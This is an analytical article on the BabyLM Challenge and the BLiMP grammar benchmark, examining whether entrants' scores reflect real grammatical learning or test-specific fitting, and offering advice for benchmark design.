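In 2023 the organisers also tested Llama 2 70B, which was trained on about two trillion tokens, and it scored 84%. These figures are not exactly comparable with scores on the full BLiMP, because the organisers removed pairs with words that were missing or very rare in the 10-million-word training text.

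The drop in 2025 followed a change in the rules. The first two contests let models train on the same text any number of times, which favoured teams with more computing power. From 2025, the organisers limited the total number of words a model could train on, including repeats, to 100 million in the smaller track and a billion in the others.

In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) retrained GPT-BERT under the new limit as a baseline. In the 100-million-word track, the best version of GPT-BERT averaged 63.0 on the language tasks, while the winning entry averaged 58.4. But the same version of GPT-BERT averaged only 57.8 when the organisers had it predict each word from the preceding words alone. Changing the scoring method, with no change in training, therefore moved the baseline's average by 5.2 points, more than the 4.6 points between it and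 the winner. Such a difference could easily count as a test-specific advantage.

Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues kept these limits for the 2026 contest and added a track for models that learn English, Dutch and Chinese (*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). *Right Tool, Right Job* reports a best English BLiMP score of 80.75% on the public leaderboard on 6 May, about ten weeks before the deadline. BLiMP scores in the contest have therefore not shown the steady rise we might expect if entrants were getting better at gaming the test, though the limit on repeated reading could have hidden such a rise.

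### Tests that teams see late

The organisers keep some tests secret until shortly before the deadline, so that teams have little time to fit their models to them. In 2023 one of these tests was the supplement to BLiMP, which contains template-made pairs about dialogue, questions and word meaning. In one type of pair, a question that begins "Can I" should get an answer that begins "You", not "I".

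If an entry's gain on BLiMP came only from features peculiar to BLiMP, the entry should not also gain on the supplement. We can roughly check this using the scores that Warstadt and colleagues report for the top three entries in each main track and the winner of the third track. Each figure is the gain over the best baseline trained on the same number of words.

| Entry | Words | Gain on BLiMP (points) | Gain on the supplement (points) |
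|---|---|---|---|
| ELC-BERT | 100 million | 10 | 9 |
| BootBERT | 100 million | 11 | 4 |
| McGill-BERT | 100 million | 9 | 3 |
| Contextualizer | 100 million | 11 | −5 |
| ELC-BERT | 10 million | 17 | 14 |
| MLSM | 10 million | 16 | 4 |
| McGill-BERT | 10 million | 12 | 15 |

The average gain was about 12 points on BLiMP and 6 on the supplement. ELC-BERT kept most of its gain on the supplement in both tracks, which is good evidence that it had learned more than how to pass BLiMP. Contextualizer had one of the highest BLiMP scores in the contest but did worse than the baseline on the supplement. This doesn't prove that its makers fitted it to BLiMP, because the supplement tests different abilities, such as keeping track of who is speaking, and a model can be bad at these and still know a good deal of English grammar.

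The later hidden tests reveal less about BLiMP. In 2024, the hidden test for text models tested knowledge of the world. The three in 2025 covered the properties of things, the past tense of invented verbs, and the order in which models learn words. For 2026, *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) names the English part of Global PIQA, a test of physical common sense. Only the past-tense test is about grammar. The hidden tests can expose a team that has fitted its model to the whole set of public tests, but a model that had learned BLiMP's templates could do as well on them as any other.

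A hidden test also can't be hidden again after it becomes public. The 2023 supplement, the 2024 test of world knowledge and the 2025 test about properties were all hidden at first, and all three are on the public list for 2026.

### What the winners trained on

*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares the winners' training text with what children hear.

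| Winner | Transcribed speech (%) | Speech to children (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ELC-BERT, 2023 | 56 | 11 |
| GPT-BERT, 2024 | 19 | 10 |
| AMLM-Hard-Decay, 2025 | 58 | 0 |
| Simple Diffusion, 2025 | 58 | 29 |

*The second column is part of the first.*

GPT-BERT had the highest BLiMP scores and the least speech in its training text. From 2024 the rules let teams choose their own text, and GPT-BERT's team used equal parts of the contest's collection, educational web pages, and text written by a language model.

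These models also differ in design, so the table can't show how much the training text affected their scores. Bazin and colleagues cite a better comparison, in which researchers trained one GPT-2 model on 4.3 million words of conversation with children and another on the same amount of Wikipedia text. Both scored 61% on BLiMP. Design and training method made a much larger difference in 2023, when ELC-BERT scored 10 points higher than the best baseline after training on the same text. Child-oriented text did help on PoSH-Bench, where GPT-2 models trained on it beat those trained on Wikipedia by 6 to 16 points.

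Bazin and colleagues conclude that child-like text has no consistent effect. They take this as a sign that the models learn differently from children, because the kind of language a model received should matter if it learned as children do. The tie at 61% is weak support for this, because the original 5-gram baseline also scored 61% on BLiMP. The two GPT-2 models may have learned little beyond local word patterns, which they could learn equally well from Wikipedia or conversation. A test that measured more grammar might have shown a difference between them.

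Some researchers have argued that language models refute the poverty of the stimulus argument. Bazin and colleagues reply that BabyLM results don't support this claim, and this conclusion is stronger than their other one. The best entries remain below human accuracy on BLiMP, and models of this size do worse on the constructions that feature in the argument. Training is also less like a child's experience than the word limits suggest. Ten passes through 100 million words expose a model to a billion words, while children have heard about 50 million by the age of five, when their syntax is already much like an adult's.

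This gap between the contest's purpose and its scores can arise without cheating. The organisers want to understand how people learn language from so little input, but within the contest's limits, a team can win with any text and any method that raises its scores.

### More direct ways to raise a score

A team could also train on BLiMP's sentences, train on text made from similar templates, or save many versions of its model and submit the one with the best BLiMP score. The word limits would not prevent this, since BLiMP's acceptable sentences total roughly half a million words, about 5% of the smaller limit and 0.5% of the larger one. No one can tell from published scores alone whether any team has done so.

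Choosing the highest-scoring of several saved copies of a model slightly inflates its reported score. Suppose a team has ten equally good copies whose BLiMP scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of half a point. The best of the ten will score about 0.8 points too high on average. That would hardly change anyone's view of what the model knows, but it could change which of two models with close scores ranks higher.

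Training on template-made text could have a larger effect, and one of the hidden tests from 2023 suggests what small models would learn from it. The test, called MSGS, has two steps:

1. Train the model further on labelled sentences for which a grammatical rule and a surface rule give the same answers. For example, "The big dog barked" gets the label 1 and "A dog barked" gets 0. The rule could be "contains an adjective" or "contains *the*".
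2. Test it on sentences for which the rules disagree, such as "A big dog barked" and "The dog barked".

Warstadt and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models needed more than a billion words of training before they relied mainly on the grammatical rule. Bazin and colleagues report that most of the 2023 entries relied more on the surface rule. A BabyLM model trained on sentences from BLiMP's templates would therefore probably learn any shortcuts those sentences allow, and its score would rise by more than its knowledge of grammar. The organisers dropped MSGS after 2023, although it was the contest's most direct test for shortcuts.

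Artificial training text can raise or lower test scores. Charpentier and colleagues describe one project that added only teaching-style questions to the training text. Its models relied too much on that style and did worse on the tests. Other projects improved their results by mixing varied artificial text with natural text, but the benefit disappeared when the artificial text dominated.

General-purpose models score slightly lower on White and Arase's rebuilt versions of BLiMP, and the small size of the drop is evidence that memorised sentences explain little of their high scores on the original. But the rebuilt versions use the same templates, so they could not reveal whether a model had learned the templates.

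### Advice for people who build tests

Many other benchmarks face similar problems. Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and selected 445 that introduced or substantially changed a language-model benchmark. Their survey does not include BLiMP, which appeared in a journal. Of the 445 papers, 78% defined what they meant to measure, but only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. Almost half of the benchmarks included synthetic examples to increase their size. These percentages are approximate because reviewers who read the same papers agreed only moderately.

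The survey ends with eight recommendations: define the ability, measure nothing else, choose representative items, report the limits of reused material, prepare for contamination, use statistics, analyse errors, and justify the test as a measure of the ability. Some of the detailed advice hardly applies to BLiMP. For example, Bean and colleagues warn that a model may fail because it can't answer in the required format, but BLiMP scores models by the probabilities they assign to sentences, so they don't have to produce an answer.

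Other recommendations apply directly, though templates change what they require:

- **Components:** Bean and colleagues advise measuring the parts of an ability separately. For BLiMP, this means publishing a score for every paradigm, since an average can hide paradigms on which a model prefers the wrong sentence.
- **Representative items:** A thousand more sentences from one template add little. Test makers need more templates and more constructions.
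- **Statistics:** Error bars have to allow for the similarity of items from the same template, or they will be far too narrow.
- **Unrelated skills:** Bean and colleagues suggest testing separately any other skill that could affect the score. N-gram models do something similar for grammar tests by showing how far local word patterns can go.

Their advice on contamination needs the most adjustment. They recommend keeping some items private and note that a program can keep a benchmark up to date by generating new tasks. Generated grammar tests have this advantage, but new sentences from the old templates can reveal only whether a model has memorised the old sentences.

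Bean and colleagues also point out that a benchmark can become contaminated even if nobody trains on its items. When researchers spend years trying to improve on the same test, the methods that suit it survive. The BabyLM winners in the table of scores all belong to one family. ELC-BERT and GPT-BERT both developed from a design called LTG-BERT, and the two 2025 winners built on GPT-BERT. The design may be good at learning from little text, or it may suit the contest's tests particularly well. The organisers could find out which by writing new templates for the rules that BLiMP covers, keeping them private, and scoring every entry on them after the deadline.
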